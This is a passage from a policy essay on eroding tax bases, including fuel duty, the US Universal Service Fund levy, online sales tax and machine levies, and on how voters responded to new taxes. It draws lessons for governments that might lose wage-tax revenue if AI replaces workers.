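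The Saudi government could triple the VAT rate in seven weeks because it had spent the previous years registering businesses and teaching them to file returns. This supports the case for starting a new tax early at a low rate, as the WTO entrants did with their consumption taxes. It's weaker evidence about how voters would react, because an absolute monarchy doesn't face elections.

Oman has gone further on paper. It introduced a 5 percent VAT in 2021, and a royal decree of June 2025 created the first personal income tax in the Gulf, at 5 percent on annual income above 42,000 rials, or about $109,000. The tax is due to start in January 2028, so as of December 2026 it has raised no revenue. It will reach only about 1 percent of the population, so it will raise little at first. Its main value is that the government will acquire registers and staff it could later use to tax more people.

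### Coal counties without a fund

Some American counties depend on coal as much as Kiribati did on phosphate. *The Risk of Fiscal Collapse in Coal-Reliant Communities* (Morris, Kaufman and Doshi, 2019) estimates that coal may pay for a third or more of the budget in Boone County, West Virginia; Campbell County, Wyoming; and Mercer County, North Dakota. Local governments tax the mines and their equipment as property and often get a share of state taxes on the coal itself.

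Boone County was among West Virginia's largest coal producers until demand collapsed in the 2010s. The county's tax base shrank as mines closed and their assessed value fell, and bankrupt companies left tax bills unpaid. In 2016 the school board closed three elementary schools and cut teaching jobs, and the state legislature had to approve emergency money so the schools could make payroll. As miners lost their pay or moved away, local shops sold less and house prices fell, which reduced other tax revenue. Morris and colleagues warn that this feedback can make the total loss much larger than the direct loss of coal revenue.

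The states differed in how much they had saved. Wyoming has paid part of its tax on minerals into a permanent trust since the 1970s and uses the income in its budget. West Virginia created a similar fund only in 2014, after more than a century of mining, and set conditions for deposits so strict that it stayed empty for years. Boone County could not have solved this by itself because it could not print money or tax profits the mining companies made elsewhere, and people could leave it far more easily than they can leave a country. A national government whose wage base shrank would have more options, but towns that depend on one kind of office work could end up in Boone's position if AI took over that work.

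### What small and mineral-rich places can show

Both Pacific countries recovered their revenue by selling something new to foreigners. Both sold access to their tuna, and Nauru was also paid to hold asylum seekers. Kiribati has about 127,000 people and Nauru about 12,000, so they can live on deals like these or on aid, but no one could pay the United States or the European Union enough to replace its wage taxes. A small fund can also invest all of its money abroad without moving prices, whereas a very large one would have to own much of its own country's economy, so its value would rise and fall with that economy.

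The source of the savings also differs. A mineral-rich government can save without taking anything from its citizens' pay, because the money is economic rent (income above what is needed to keep the mine in production). An ordinary government has to tax people or borrow, and borrowing to buy shares makes money only if the shares return more than the interest on the debt. Running out of phosphate could not itself raise the value of phosphate savings, but a fund of shares could gain value if AI moved income from wages to profits. That possible gain is the main argument for proposals that governments take stakes in AI companies.

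The experience with withdrawals applies better to AI, because it depends more on how governments behave than on minerals. Officials in Nauru and Kiribati knew for decades when the money would end, yet both governments spent temporary income on permanent commitments. A legislature that had built a fund to replace wage taxes would face the same temptation every year before the wages disappeared, and unlike Nauru and Kiribati, it would not know how many years were left.

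## Tax bases eroded by new technology: motor fuel, telephones and shop sales

Unlike phosphate, which ran out, driving, phoning and shopping continued, but people switched to electric cars, internet services and sellers in other states, which the old taxes missed. Employers could similarly switch to AI. Governments usually saw these losses early but took many years to act. The worst case is a levy on American phone companies. Its rate rose from under 6 percent in 2000 to 42 percent at the end of 2026.

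### Motor fuel

The yield of a fuel tax depends on three things:

revenue = tax per litre × litres used per kilometre × kilometres driven

Better engines reduce the fuel burned per mile, and electric cars burn none, however far people drive. Inflation also erodes the value of a per-gallon tax if legislators leave the rate alone. Congress last raised the US federal petrol tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon, and prices have more than doubled since. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year pays $110 in a car that does 20 miles to the gallon, $74 in one that does 30, and nothing in an electric car. The tax is meant to pay for roads, and since 2008 Congress has covered the shortfall by moving about $275 billion into the highway fund, nearly all of it from the general budget.

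Britain's fuel duty raised about £24 billion in 2024–25, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, expects that to halve by the 2030s, according to TransportXtra's *Electric car drivers will pay a mileage*. By 2030, about one driver in five would pay nothing equivalent to fuel duty, while the others would pay an average of £480 a year.

Norway is furthest along in the switch to electric cars, which make up nearly all new cars there. It had also exempted them from purchase tax and VAT, so it lost revenue from those taxes as well as from fuel tax. Its revenue from cars and fuel has roughly halved in real terms since the late 2000s. The government has since withdrawn some exemptions and let toll roads charge electric cars. It has no national charge per kilometre, and its large oil fund allows it to delay introducing one.

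| Country | Charge by distance | Start | Collection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | About 6.95 krónur per km for cars, more for heavier vehicles | 2024 for electric cars, 2026 for all vehicles | Owners report odometer readings to the tax authority | In force; fuel tax abolished |
| New Zealand | NZ$76 per 1,000 km for light vehicles | 1970s for diesel, 2024 for electric cars | Owners buy distance licences | In force for diesel and electric; no date for petrol |
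| Britain | 3p per mile for electric cars, 1.5p for plug-in hybrids | April 2028 | Drivers estimate mileage and pay with annual vehicle duty | Announced, not yet collected |
| United States | No national charge | Oregon 2015 (volunteers), Hawaii 2025 (electric cars) | Varies by state | Federal petrol tax unchanged |
| Norway | None | – | – | Relies on tolls and other car taxes |

In 2024 Iceland introduced a charge of 6 krónur per kilometre for electric cars, which paid no fuel tax, and 2 krónur for plug-in hybrids. CiTTi Magazine's *Iceland moves to nationwide fuel-neutral per-kilometre charging for all road vehicles* reports that parliament voted in December 2025 to extend the charge to every vehicle from 1 January 2026. Iceland abolished fuel tax on that date, and pump prices fell by around 30 percent, according to the specialist blog Road Pricing (2026). According to Iceland Revenue and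 Customs' *Registration and payment of the kilometre fee on vehicles* (2026), owners are responsible for recording the odometer reading, so the system needs no tracking device.

Iceland's switch from a fuel tax to a charge per kilometre moved some of the tax burden from drivers of less efficient cars to drivers of more efficient ones. In New Zealand currency, the old tax averaged about $1.15 a litre and the new charge starts at 9.4 cents a kilometre, according to Transporting New Zealand's *Iceland the first cab off the rank with universal RUC*. At those rates, leaving aside Iceland's separate carbon tax, the driver of a car that uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres pays about the same as before. At 5 litres the driver pays over 60 percent more, and at 12 litres about a third less. A distance charge keeps revenue from falling as engines improve or drivers switch to electric cars, but it no longer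 rewards people for buying a car that burns less fuel.

New Zealand already charged diesel vehicles by distance. In August 2025 its Cabinet agreed to extend this to petrol cars and abolish the petrol tax of about 70 cents a litre (New Zealand National Party, *Next steps on replacing petrol tax with electronic road user charges*, 2025). A bill followed in November to modernise the distance-charging system, which still ran on paper licences. The transport agency, NZTA, gives no date for the switch in *Replacing fuel tax with road user charges*. The government will first judge whether private companies can handle billing for another 3.5 million vehicles, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Transitioning All Vehicles to RUC FAQs*.

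The British charge is deliberately simple. Drivers will estimate their mileage and pay the charge with their existing vehicle duty. In its *Consultation on the introduction of electric vehicle excise duty (eVED)*, the UK government defends this method as needing little paperwork and respecting privacy. The charge is also deliberately low. The average driver's £480 in fuel duty, at about 6p a mile, implies 8,000 miles a year, and an electric car owner will pay £240 for that distance. So even if every car in Britain were electric, the charge would replace only about half of the fuel duty that cars used to bring in. It would replace none of the duty from vans, which it doesn't cover, according to ICAEW's *How will the new duty on electric cars work?* The OBR expects the charge to raise £1.1 billion in its first year and £1.9 billion in 2030–31, according to Autocar's article *Budget 2025* (2025).

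### A levy on phone calls

Legislators mostly left fuel-tax rates unchanged as the base shrank, so revenue fell. With the US Universal Service Fund, by contrast, the revenue is fixed in advance and the rate is adjusted to raise it.

The fund subsidises phone and internet connections for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. It paid out $8.45 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) raises the money by charging phone companies a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls and some leased lines. Most companies add the charge to customers' bills. Revenue from selling internet access is exempt. The FCC resets the percentage every quarter.

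In the series below, the figures for 2000 come from *Financing Universal Telephone Service* (Webre 2005), a CBO paper, and Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Expected to Hit Record 39.3 Percent*. The later figures come from the FCC's *Universal Service Monitoring Report* (2025), except for the last row. That row is the figure in *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026), from USAC, the company that runs the Universal Service Fund, multiplied by four.

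| Year | Revenue subject to the levy, $ billion | Rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 80.6 | under 6 |
| 2016 | 57.5 | 17.4 to 18.2 |
| 2020 | 41.4 | 19.6 to 27.1 |
| 2024 | 32.9 | 32.8 to 35.8 |
| Fourth quarter 2026 (annual rate) | 27.6 | 42.0 |

The Universal Service Fund contribution rate will be 48.3 percent in the first quarter of 2027, its third record in a row (Neenan 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). Programme costs also vary from quarter to quarter, and higher costs probably explain part of the increase. If costs had stayed the same, taxable revenue would have had to fall by 9 percent in three months to produce it.

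The companies' reported revenue includes the levy they collect from customers, and the FCC subtracts it before setting the rate. Roughly, then,

rate = programme costs ÷ (reported revenue − programme costs)

With costs of $8.45 billion and revenue of $32.9 billion, the formula gives a rate of 35 percent, about what companies paid in 2024. It also shows why the increases have become steeper. If costs stay at $8 billion, a fall in revenue from $60 billion to $50 billion raises the rate from 15 to 19 percent, while a fall from $40 billion to $30 billion raises it from 25 to 36 percent. The rate would reach 100 percent if revenue fell to $16 billion.

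Higher spending explained most of the early increases. Webre found that between 2000 and 2003 the fund's spending grew by 32 percent while the base fell by only 5 percent. That changed after about 2011, when the fund paid out $8.1 billion. Spending has hardly moved since, while the base has fallen by more than half.

*Bridging the Gap* (2025) stresses that the industry as a whole did not shrink. Companies that file with the FCC reported total revenue of $516 billion in 2015 and $578 billion in 2024. Over those years their exempt revenue rose from $301 billion to $469 billion, while their mobile revenue classed as telecommunications fell from $75 billion to $27 billion. Americans still pay their mobile bills, but companies now record most of each bill as data.

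### Does a higher rate speed up the exit?

As a matter of arithmetic, a smaller tax base needs a higher rate to raise the same revenue. The spiral also depends on a claim about behaviour, that the higher rate drives more revenue out of the base.

A higher levy gives companies more reason to record less of their revenue as interstate calls. Suppose a company sells calls and internet access together for $80 a month and records $20 of it as interstate calls. The levy is $1.20 at the old rate of 6 percent and $8.40 at the new rate of 42 percent. Recording $10 instead would save 60 cents at the old rate and $4.20 at the new one. The FCC's *Universal Service Contribution Methodology* (2012) acknowledges that companies selling bundles have a reason to allocate revenue this way. The *USForward Report* (2021), from INCOMPAS, a trade association that wants the levy extended to broadband, says companies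 do record only a small part of each bundle as calls.

But the base has not shrunk faster as the rate has risen. It fell by about 7 percent a year between 2015 and 2020, when the rate was mostly around 20 percent. It fell by under 6 percent a year between 2020 and 2024, when the rate was mostly around 30 percent, and has fallen by about 7 percent a year since then. If the rising rate and the shrinking base strongly reinforced each other, the decline should have accelerated. Customers were probably leaving anyway for mobile data and internet calls, which were better or cheaper, and it is uncertain how much the levy added to the decline. The burden on the remaining customers, who tend to be people and businesses that still rely on voice calls, has clearly accelerated.

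Webre cites estimates that each dollar the fund raised cost the economy a further $0.64 to $1.47, though he thought these were probably too high. The rate has multiplied since he wrote, so the cost per dollar raised is probably higher now.

### Twenty-five years of interim measures

In 2001 the FCC opened a proceeding to reform the levy. In *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (2002), it warned that customers were moving to mobile and internet services and that the base was declining, and it adopted what it called interim measures. The main one raised the share of revenue that mobile companies could assume to be interstate from 15 to 28.5 percent. In 2006 the FCC raised that share to 37.1 percent and extended the levy to companies that sell internet phone calls. Neither step applied the levy to internet access, and the reform proceeding is still open.

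In 2002 many companies agreed on a replacement, a flat charge for each connection to the network, but not on who should pay it. Webre's estimates for a related plan, a charge on each phone number, show why. Under the existing rules, local phone companies would have paid 31 percent of the levy in 2007 and long-distance companies 37 percent. Under a charge on numbers, local companies would have paid 55 percent and long-distance companies 13 percent.

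Broadband posed a similar problem. In the early 2000s companies paid the levy on internet access over phone lines but not over television cables, which favoured cable. In 2005 the FCC ended this unequal treatment by exempting phone-line internet access too, which took the fastest-growing service out of the base.

INCOMPAS calculates that charging broadband would bring the rate below 4 percent. The FCC's chair at the time warned in 2024 that this would raise broadband customers' bills. Telecom companies would prefer the charge to fall on the big technology firms whose services fill their networks, and the current chair, Brendan Carr, supports this (Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Working Group Looking for FCC Briefing*). The technology firms reply that they already invest in networks and that the FCC has no authority over them. Congress could also pay for the fund from general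 taxation, but recipients fear annual budget fights.

The levy has been in court for years. The Supreme Court upheld its basic structure in 2025, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had never had authority to create USAC, and cancelled the levy's rate for the last quarter of 2025 (Clement 2026, *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*). Neenan reports that consumer groups plan to challenge that decision.

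### Sellers without a shop in the state

The states that adopted sales taxes in the 1930s relied on shopkeepers to collect them. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota* that a state could make a seller collect the tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. The case concerned a mail-order company, and online retail barely existed. When a seller didn't collect the tax, the buyer still owed it as a "use tax", but buyers had to report it themselves and few did.

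The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated the loss at $8 billion to $13 billion for 2017, or about 2 to 3 percent of state and local general sales tax revenue. The Supreme Court mentioned other estimates of up to $33 billion. The lower range is more believable, because by 2017 many large sellers, including Amazon, were already collecting the tax.

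In its *Quill* ruling, the Supreme Court invited Congress to change the rule. Many states simplified and harmonised their sales taxes in the 2000s, partly to show that distant sellers could comply. In 2013 the Senate voted 69 to 27 for a bill to let states require these sellers to collect the tax, but the House never voted on it. Small online sellers and the marketplaces they used opposed it, as did anti-tax groups and politicians from states with no sales tax.

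South Dakota challenged *Quill* in 2016 by passing a law that it expected the courts to strike down under that ruling. The law required any seller with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in the state to collect its sales tax. In June 2018, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the Supreme Court upheld this approach by five votes to four and overruled *Quill*. By January 2023, all 45 states with a statewide sales tax had a similar rule in force.

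Most states also made marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay responsible for tax on sales by the small businesses that use them, much as employers are responsible for withholding income tax from wages. A state could then deal with a few large companies that kept complete electronic records instead of thousands of small sellers or millions of buyers.

The 26-year wait ended without any new tax, because the states already had a legal claim on the money and lacked only someone to collect it. Governments that lose wage taxes would be in a weaker position, because in most countries nobody owes tax on the work an AI system does, only on any profit from that work.

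### The larger leak

States have lost more sales-tax revenue to the gradual shift in household spending from goods to services than to online shopping, and they could have prevented this loss by taxing more services. Goods made up about half of American household spending in 1970 and make up about a third now. Most states tax goods but not most services, a choice dating from the 1930s. The sales-tax base has therefore shrunk from around half of personal income in the 1970s to little more than a third. The typical state sales-tax rate has risen from a little over 3 percent to 6 percent.

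Florida tried to broaden its sales tax base instead. In July 1987 it began taxing a wide range of services, including advertising and legal work. Advertisers cancelled campaigns and conventions in the state, and broadcasters and newspapers attacked the tax. The legislature repealed it within six months and raised the general sales tax rate from 5 to 6 percent. Massachusetts and Michigan later repealed taxes on services within days of their taking effect.

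Taxing out-of-state sellers was politically easier than taxing services. Those sellers have no vote where the buyer lives, and local shops wanted them to face the same tax. A tax on services falls on lawyers, builders and hairdressers who live in the state, and every customer notices it. By contrast, raising an existing rate by a quarter or half a percentage point angers no particular group. Some states have still extended their taxes to more services. In 2025 Maryland began charging 3 percent on data and information-technology services, and Washington applied its sales tax to advertising and several business services.

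The sales tax has gone through a slower version of the phone levy's spiral and remains healthier. Its base is still broad, and people cannot easily replace a washing machine with a service, whereas the phone levy began with a narrow base and a close substitute for everything in it.

### Why action took so long

Iceland dealt with its loss of fuel tax revenue in a few years. The FCC has spent 25 years on the shrinking telephone base, the states waited 26 years for *Wayfair*, and Congress has topped up the highway fund since 2008 without changing the fuel tax. It helped that Iceland is a small island with little cross-border traffic and that most of its people live around one city. Its parliament could also pass the new charge and abolish the old tax at the same time.

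The FCC and the states could measure their losses but could not fully control the rules. The FCC can charge only companies covered by the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the states needed Congress or the Supreme Court to let them require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax.

Delay was also easy for a long time. Congress could borrow, the states could raise rates and the FCC's formula kept revenue coming in. Each method hid the loss from voters, so there was no emergency like those that had led to new taxes in the 1930s and in wartime. Meanwhile, more people and companies came to benefit from keeping the new technology untaxed. Britain will bring in its mileage charge while most drivers still pay fuel duty, which should make it easier to pass than in Norway.

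### Whether the new taxes slowed the new technology

The evidence is that taxes slow the adoption of new technology somewhat but do not stop it, though companies facing a new tax usually say it will hold back innovation.

The OBR forecasts that Britain's mileage charge will reduce electric-car sales by 440,000 by March 2031, because it raises the cost of owning one. That is a noticeable loss in a market of about two million new cars a year, though the same budget put more money into grants for buyers, which should offset part of it. Electric-car sales fell sharply in Iceland and New Zealand in 2024, when their charges began, but this is weak evidence of the charges' effect. Iceland had ended a VAT exemption and New Zealand a purchase subsidy at the end of 2023, and buyers had rushed to beat the deadlines.

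Online shopping offers a better test, because Amazon began collecting sales tax in different states at different times. The economists Baugh, Ben-David and Park compared households' spending before and after collection began and found that purchases from Amazon fell by about 9 percent. Online sales still grew from about 10 percent of American retail sales when the Supreme Court decided *Wayfair* to about 16 percent in 2024.

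The only evidence on how broadband subscribers would respond to the phone levy is a survey. Just under 1 percent said they would cancel if the levy were added to their internet bills, according to Telecompetitor's *Expanding USF Contribution Base Wouldn't Hurt Broadband Adoption*. The study was done for NTCA, a rural telecom group whose members receive money from the levy, and people are poor at predicting how they will react to a price. Still, the increases it asked about were small, and few households would now give up the internet over a few dollars.

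Leaving the new technology untaxed, by contrast, speeds its adoption. An employer who pays 100 for a worker taxed at 35 percent gives the worker 65 and the government 35. The employer would choose an untaxed AI system that costs 90 to run, even though the worker would do the job for 65. If governments then raised the tax on wages to 47 percent to make up for lost revenue, and workers still insisted on taking home 65, the employer would have to pay 123. An AI system costing 110 would now be cheaper too. Wage taxes would be in the same spiral as the phone levy, which is the best argument for taxing some of the value that AI produces, through taxes on profits, consumption or tokens, before the rate on wages has to rise.

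## Earlier attempts to move taxes off wages, and how voters responded

Starting in the late 1970s, trade unionists and Social Democrats in West Germany and Austria promoted a tax on the value that machines produce, but neither country adopted it. Other governments moved taxes off wages or onto broader bases, and most of their new taxes outlasted the politicians who introduced them.

### The machine levy

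West Germany and Austria funded pensions mainly through contributions on wages, with employers paying half or more. West Germany's Social Democrats (SPD) wanted to charge the employer's share on the firm's value added instead, because they expected automation to shrink the wages that funded the system. Austria's trade union federation called for a similar change at its 1983 congress. The social minister, Alfred Dallinger, then made it a central issue in Austrian social policy, according to Schwarz's *Lohnunabhängige Sozialabgaben*.

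Opponents called it a machine tax, although the levy would have fallen on wages too. A firm's gross value added consists of its wages, profits, interest payments and depreciation (the wear on its machines and buildings). Three essays on pension reform by Krupp, Niemeyer and Bäcker (1987), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, include an analysis of the SPD plan by Gerhard Bäcker, who worked at the German trade unions' research institute. The levy was meant to raise the same total as the old contribution, so

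levy rate = contribution rate on wages × (insured wages ÷ value added)

In 1978 the employer's contribution of 9 percent of insured wages was equivalent to a levy of 3.68 percent of value added. Insured wages were therefore about 41 percent of value added.

Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and pays insured wages of 60. Its contribution is 5.40 under the old system and 3.68 under the levy. If it replaces half its staff with machines and its value added stays the same, its contribution falls to 2.70 under the old system but stays at 3.68 under the levy.

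Supporters thought this was fairer as well as safer. A firm that laid people off paid less into the pension and unemployment systems just as those systems had to support its former workers. There was also little room to raise contributions on wages. Schwarz calculated that in 1985 an Austrian worker with gross pay of 200,000 schillings cost the employer about 260,000 and took home about 142,000. He thought high rates encouraged people to hide part of their pay, which pushed up the rates on pay they could not hide.

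Employers and Helmut Kohl's government, which replaced the SPD-led one in 1982, objected that the levy might be unconstitutional and would slow growth, raise prices and hurt exports. They also said it would break the link between workers' contributions and their pensions. In Austria, opponents denounced Dallinger as a machine-breaker (Quart 2016), although he wanted to change where the money came from, not to raise more of it.

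Bäcker's objections carry more weight because he shared the unions' aims. He argued that a levy designed to raise the same total as before would bring in nothing extra at first, and would grow faster than wage contributions only if labour's share of income kept falling. Insured wages had grown at least as fast as value added in the 1960s and 1970s. Labour's share then fell from 73.5 percent in 1980 to 68.6 percent in 1986, but he wanted unions to reverse this by bargaining for higher pay and shorter hours.

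He also thought the sums were too small to save many jobs or do much harm. The change would have moved DM 9.9 billion, or 0.8 percent of national product, between employers. In a simulation of 1972 to 1982, it reduced investment by about 0.1 percent. It also would not have hit the industries that people associated with robots. Manufacturers, builders and mines would have paid less, because they still employed many people. Farmers, shops, banks, energy companies and landlords would have paid more.

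Bäcker's last objection was that employers would add the levy to their prices. The levy would then work like a VAT without reduced rates for necessities, and poor people and pensioners would pay much of it.

His point about labour's share was stronger in 1987 than it is now. If the share had stayed constant, the levy would have yielded no more than wage contributions. Given the fall he reports, a levy introduced in 1980 would have yielded about 7 percent more than wage contributions in 1986. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, it would yield a third more. The objection about prices applies as much to AI as it did to robots.

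Pension finances improved in both countries, so neither government had to decide quickly. By 1986 German pension revenue exceeded spending again after benefit cuts, higher contribution rates and a recovery in employment. In Austria, a legal change that took effect in 1985 eased the shortage, and the government ruled out the levy for that parliamentary term. Dallinger died in 1989. Experts continued to discuss the levy, and Schmähl (2009) still listed it among the possible changes to German contributions.

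Denmark and Italy did adopt versions of it. In 1988 Denmark replaced several employer contributions with a levy of 2.5 percent on roughly the same base as VAT. It had already repealed the levy when the European Court of Justice ruled in 1992 that European law did not allow a second tax so similar to VAT. In 1998 Italy replaced employers' health contributions with IRAP, a regional tax on value added, which the court upheld in 2006. Firms resented paying it on wages even in years when they made a loss. Governments gradually let firms deduct more of their wage costs, and since 2015 firms have been able to deduct the full cost of permanent employees. The tax survived, but most of its base is now profit and interest.

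In the late 2010s Xavier Oberson, a tax lawyer at the University of Geneva, proposed taxing firms on the estimated salaries of the workers their robots had replaced. The reaction was "intense" and negative, he says in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Unlike a levy on value added, his tax would require officials to decide which machines had replaced people. He modelled it on Switzerland's tax on the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants. In September 2025 Swiss voters chose to abolish that tax, which many owners disliked because it taxed them on income they never received.

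### France widens the base

France kept its wage contributions but added a tax on almost every kind of income. Michel Rocard's government introduced the *contribution sociale généralisée* (CSG) in February 1991 at a rate of 1.1 percent on wages, pensions, unemployment benefits, rent, interest and dividends. A motion of no confidence over the plan had failed by only five votes in November 1990.

Governments of both left and right then increased the rate to 2.4 percent in 1993, 3.4 percent in 1997 and 7.5 percent in 1998. Alongside the 1998 increase, Lionel Jospin's government cut employees' health contributions from 5.5 to 0.75 percent of pay. The CSG raised around half a percent of GDP in its first year. By 2017 it was raising about €99 billion, which was more than 4 percent of GDP and more than the ordinary income tax raised.

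Nearly all of this growth came from the higher rate. Each percentage point of CSG raised between 0.5 and 0.6 percent of GDP at the start and still does, so the base has kept pace with the economy. The tax still depends heavily on wages, since earnings supply around two-thirds of the revenue. But because it taxes wages and capital income at similar rates, it loses little revenue when income shifts from wages to capital, unless companies keep the profits or pay them to owners abroad.

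In January 2018 President Emmanuel Macron's government raised the CSG rate by another 1.7 points, to 9.2 percent on wages. In return it abolished employee contributions worth 3.15 percent of pay, in two steps over the year. An employee with gross pay of €2,000 a month paid about €34 more in CSG and, by the autumn, €63 less in contributions. A pensioner with €2,000 a month also paid €34 more but saved nothing, because pensioners did not pay these contributions. The government told pensioners that many of them would gain from a cut in the housing tax, but the cut arrived only in the autumn.

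Pensioners marched in March 2018, and many joined the yellow-vest protests that began that November over fuel taxes. In December Macron withdrew the tax increase for pensioners with incomes below €2,000 a month. Employees kept their gain, and the higher rate still applied to wages, capital income and larger pensions.

Pensioners are likely to lose from any move away from wage taxes, because they no longer pay them. A government can compensate them by raising pensions, but that uses up some of the new revenue.

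### Raising VAT to cut contributions

In the 2005 German election, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats promised to raise VAT from 16 to 18 percent and use the money to cut unemployment insurance contributions. The Social Democrats put up posters against the "Merkel tax". Her party's lead shrank from about 20 points in early summer to one point on election day, though her adviser Paul Kirchhof's plan for a flat income tax also lost her votes. The two parties then formed a coalition and raised VAT by three points, more than either had proposed.

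The new rate of 19 percent took effect in January 2007. One of the three added points helped fund a cut in unemployment contributions, and the other two went to federal and state budgets. Savings at the employment agency paid for a further cut, and the contribution fell from 6.5 to 4.2 percent of pay. Pension contributions rose by 0.4 points on the same day. Since employers pay half of each contribution, their labour costs fell by just under 1 percent of wages.

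The IMF economists Carare and Danninger estimated in 2008 that businesses passed on about three-quarters of the VAT increase to customers, partly by raising prices during 2006. By that estimate, the VAT increase raised overall consumer prices by only about 1 percent, because food, rent and some other items were taxed at lower rates or not at all.

The effect on jobs is less certain. Economists in the German debate commonly estimated that cutting contributions by one percentage point would create about 100,000 jobs, or a quarter of a percent of employment. This figure came from models and depended on unions not seeking higher wages to offset higher prices. Unemployment fell by about 700,000 in 2007, but the economy was booming and the government had recently reformed unemployment benefits, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the tax change.

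The French right suffered more at the polls for a smaller attempt. Between the two rounds of the 2007 parliamentary elections, a minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, declined on television to rule out a "social VAT" that would replace contributions. His party won 313 seats after polls had pointed to more than 400. President Nicolas Sarkozy tried again in early 2012. His law raised VAT from 19.6 to 21.2 percent from October and cut employers' family contributions by about €13 billion. He lost the presidential election in May, and the new Socialist majority repealed the increase before it took effect.

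Sarkozy was already unpopular, so his defeat alone is weak evidence about social VAT. Better evidence comes from his successor, François Hollande, who gave employers a tax credit on their wage bills and paid for part of it by raising VAT to 20 percent in January 2014. This was much the same exchange on a smaller scale, but it was not called social VAT and no election was close. The VAT rate has stayed at 20 percent.

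### New broad taxes at the ballot box

The four best-known fights over new broad taxes were about replacing taxes other than wage contributions. They are useful because each government offered voters something in return.

| Country | New tax | Compensation | Electoral cost | What happened to the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 7 percent VAT (GST) from 1991, replacing a 13.5 percent tax on manufacturers | Quarterly payments to poorer households; no GST on basic groceries | Governing party fell from 169 seats in 1988 to 2 in 1993 | Survives at 5 percent |
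| Japan | 3 percent consumption tax from April 1989, replacing excises on selected goods | Larger cuts in income and company taxes | Governing party lost its upper-house majority in July 1989 | Survives; standard rate 10 percent since 2019 |
| Australia | 10 percent GST from July 2000, replacing a wholesale sales tax and some state taxes | Income-tax cuts, higher pensions and benefits; later, no GST on basic food | Coalition won in 1998 with 49 percent of the two-party vote and 14 fewer seats | Survives at 10 percent |
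| Britain | Flat charge on each adult (poll tax), Scotland 1989, England and Wales 1990, replacing a property tax | Rebates of up to 80 percent for the poorest | Margaret Thatcher lost the leadership in November 1990 | Abolished in 1993 |

Canada's election result was the most dramatic and the hardest to attribute to the tax. The country had been in recession, the government had failed to settle Quebec's place in the constitution, and two new regional parties took most of the governing party's seats. Still, the GST was vulnerable because it looked like a new tax. It was meant to raise about as much as the tax it replaced, but that tax had been hidden in factory prices, while shops added the GST at the till. The opposition Liberals promised to replace the GST, won the election, and kept it because they needed the money.

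In July 2010, British Columbia merged its sales tax with the federal GST, which extended the provincial tax to restaurant meals and many services. Before the 2009 election, the government had said it was not planning this. A petition forced a referendum, and the government offered to cut the combined rate from 12 to 10 percent if voters kept the tax. In August 2011, 55 percent voted to abolish it.

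Japan offers stronger evidence because the same tax has hurt governments repeatedly. Prime Minister Ohira dropped a plan for a consumption tax during the 1979 campaign, and Nakasone withdrew another in 1987. Takeshita passed one in 1988, and the tax and a bribery scandal both contributed to his resignation the next year. In 2012 Yoshihiko Noda's government legislated to double the rate from 5 to 10 percent, and his party fell from 230 seats to 57. Shinzo Abe twice postponed the final increase and won the elections that followed. He also won in 2017, against a divided opposition, while promising to go ahead with the increase and to spend more of the proceeds on childcare and education.

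Australians rejected a 15 percent goods and services tax (GST) in 1993, when the opposition lost an election it had expected to win. John Howard proposed his own version shortly before the 1998 election, with a detailed list of who would gain. He still lost the national vote and kept power only because of how his votes were spread across constituencies. After the tax took effect, the Labor opposition campaigned in 2001 to roll back part of it and lost.

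These cases probably make new consumption taxes look politically riskier than they are, since people remember the disasters. New Zealand's Labour government introduced a 10 percent GST in October 1986, together with income-tax cuts and higher benefits, and won more votes in 1987 than in 1984.

### What compensation could and could not do

The poll tax failed for reasons beyond voters' general dislike of new taxes. Every adult in a district owed the same amount, so a cleaner paid as much as a company director unless the cleaner qualified for a rebate. A house with three adults received three bills. The government expected the average charge in England to be £278 in the first year, but it was about £363. Councils had to collect from individuals rather than from houses or shops, and millions of people paid late or not at all. Like property tax in the 1930s, the tax was still due if a household's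 income fell.

Rebates helped the poorest people but not those just above them, who also had little money and faced large increases. In 1991 the government tried to fix this by raising VAT from 15 to 17.5 percent and using the money to cut each poll tax bill by £140. It abolished the poll tax two years later but kept the higher VAT rate. The poll tax had nearly brought down the government, but VAT was less visible to voters, and the government raised it without much trouble and won the 1992 election.

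Compensating taxpayers on average did not satisfy people who could see they would lose. Japanese taxpayers as a group received more in tax cuts than they paid in consumption tax, but retired people and those with low incomes gained little from lower income tax. In France, employees gained overall in 2018 but pensioners did not. Timing also mattered, since Macron's housing-tax cut and British Columbia's lower rate came after people were already angry.

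This is a problem for a government that wants to replace wage taxes because of AI. These packages usually offered a wage tax cut, which gives nothing to someone who has lost a job. Canada's quarterly payment is a better model, because people receive it whether or not they work. But it was designed only to cover the sales tax on modest spending, and people without wages would need far more.

### When voters accept taxing the rich

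Consumption taxes are unpopular, but taxing the owners of AI may also be politically difficult. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) covers top rates of income and inheritance tax in 20 countries over about two centuries. Mass mobilisation for war reliably led to high rates, but wider voting rights and greater inequality did not. The top US income-tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, while countries that stayed out of the First World War raised theirs much less.

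They argue that voters support high taxes on the rich when they believe the state has unfairly favored the rich. Governments conscripted young men to fight while factory owners profited from military orders, so heavy taxes on the rich restored some equality of sacrifice. General claims that the rich can afford to pay were less persuasive. The equal-sacrifice argument weakened as armies became smaller and more professional, and top rates came down.

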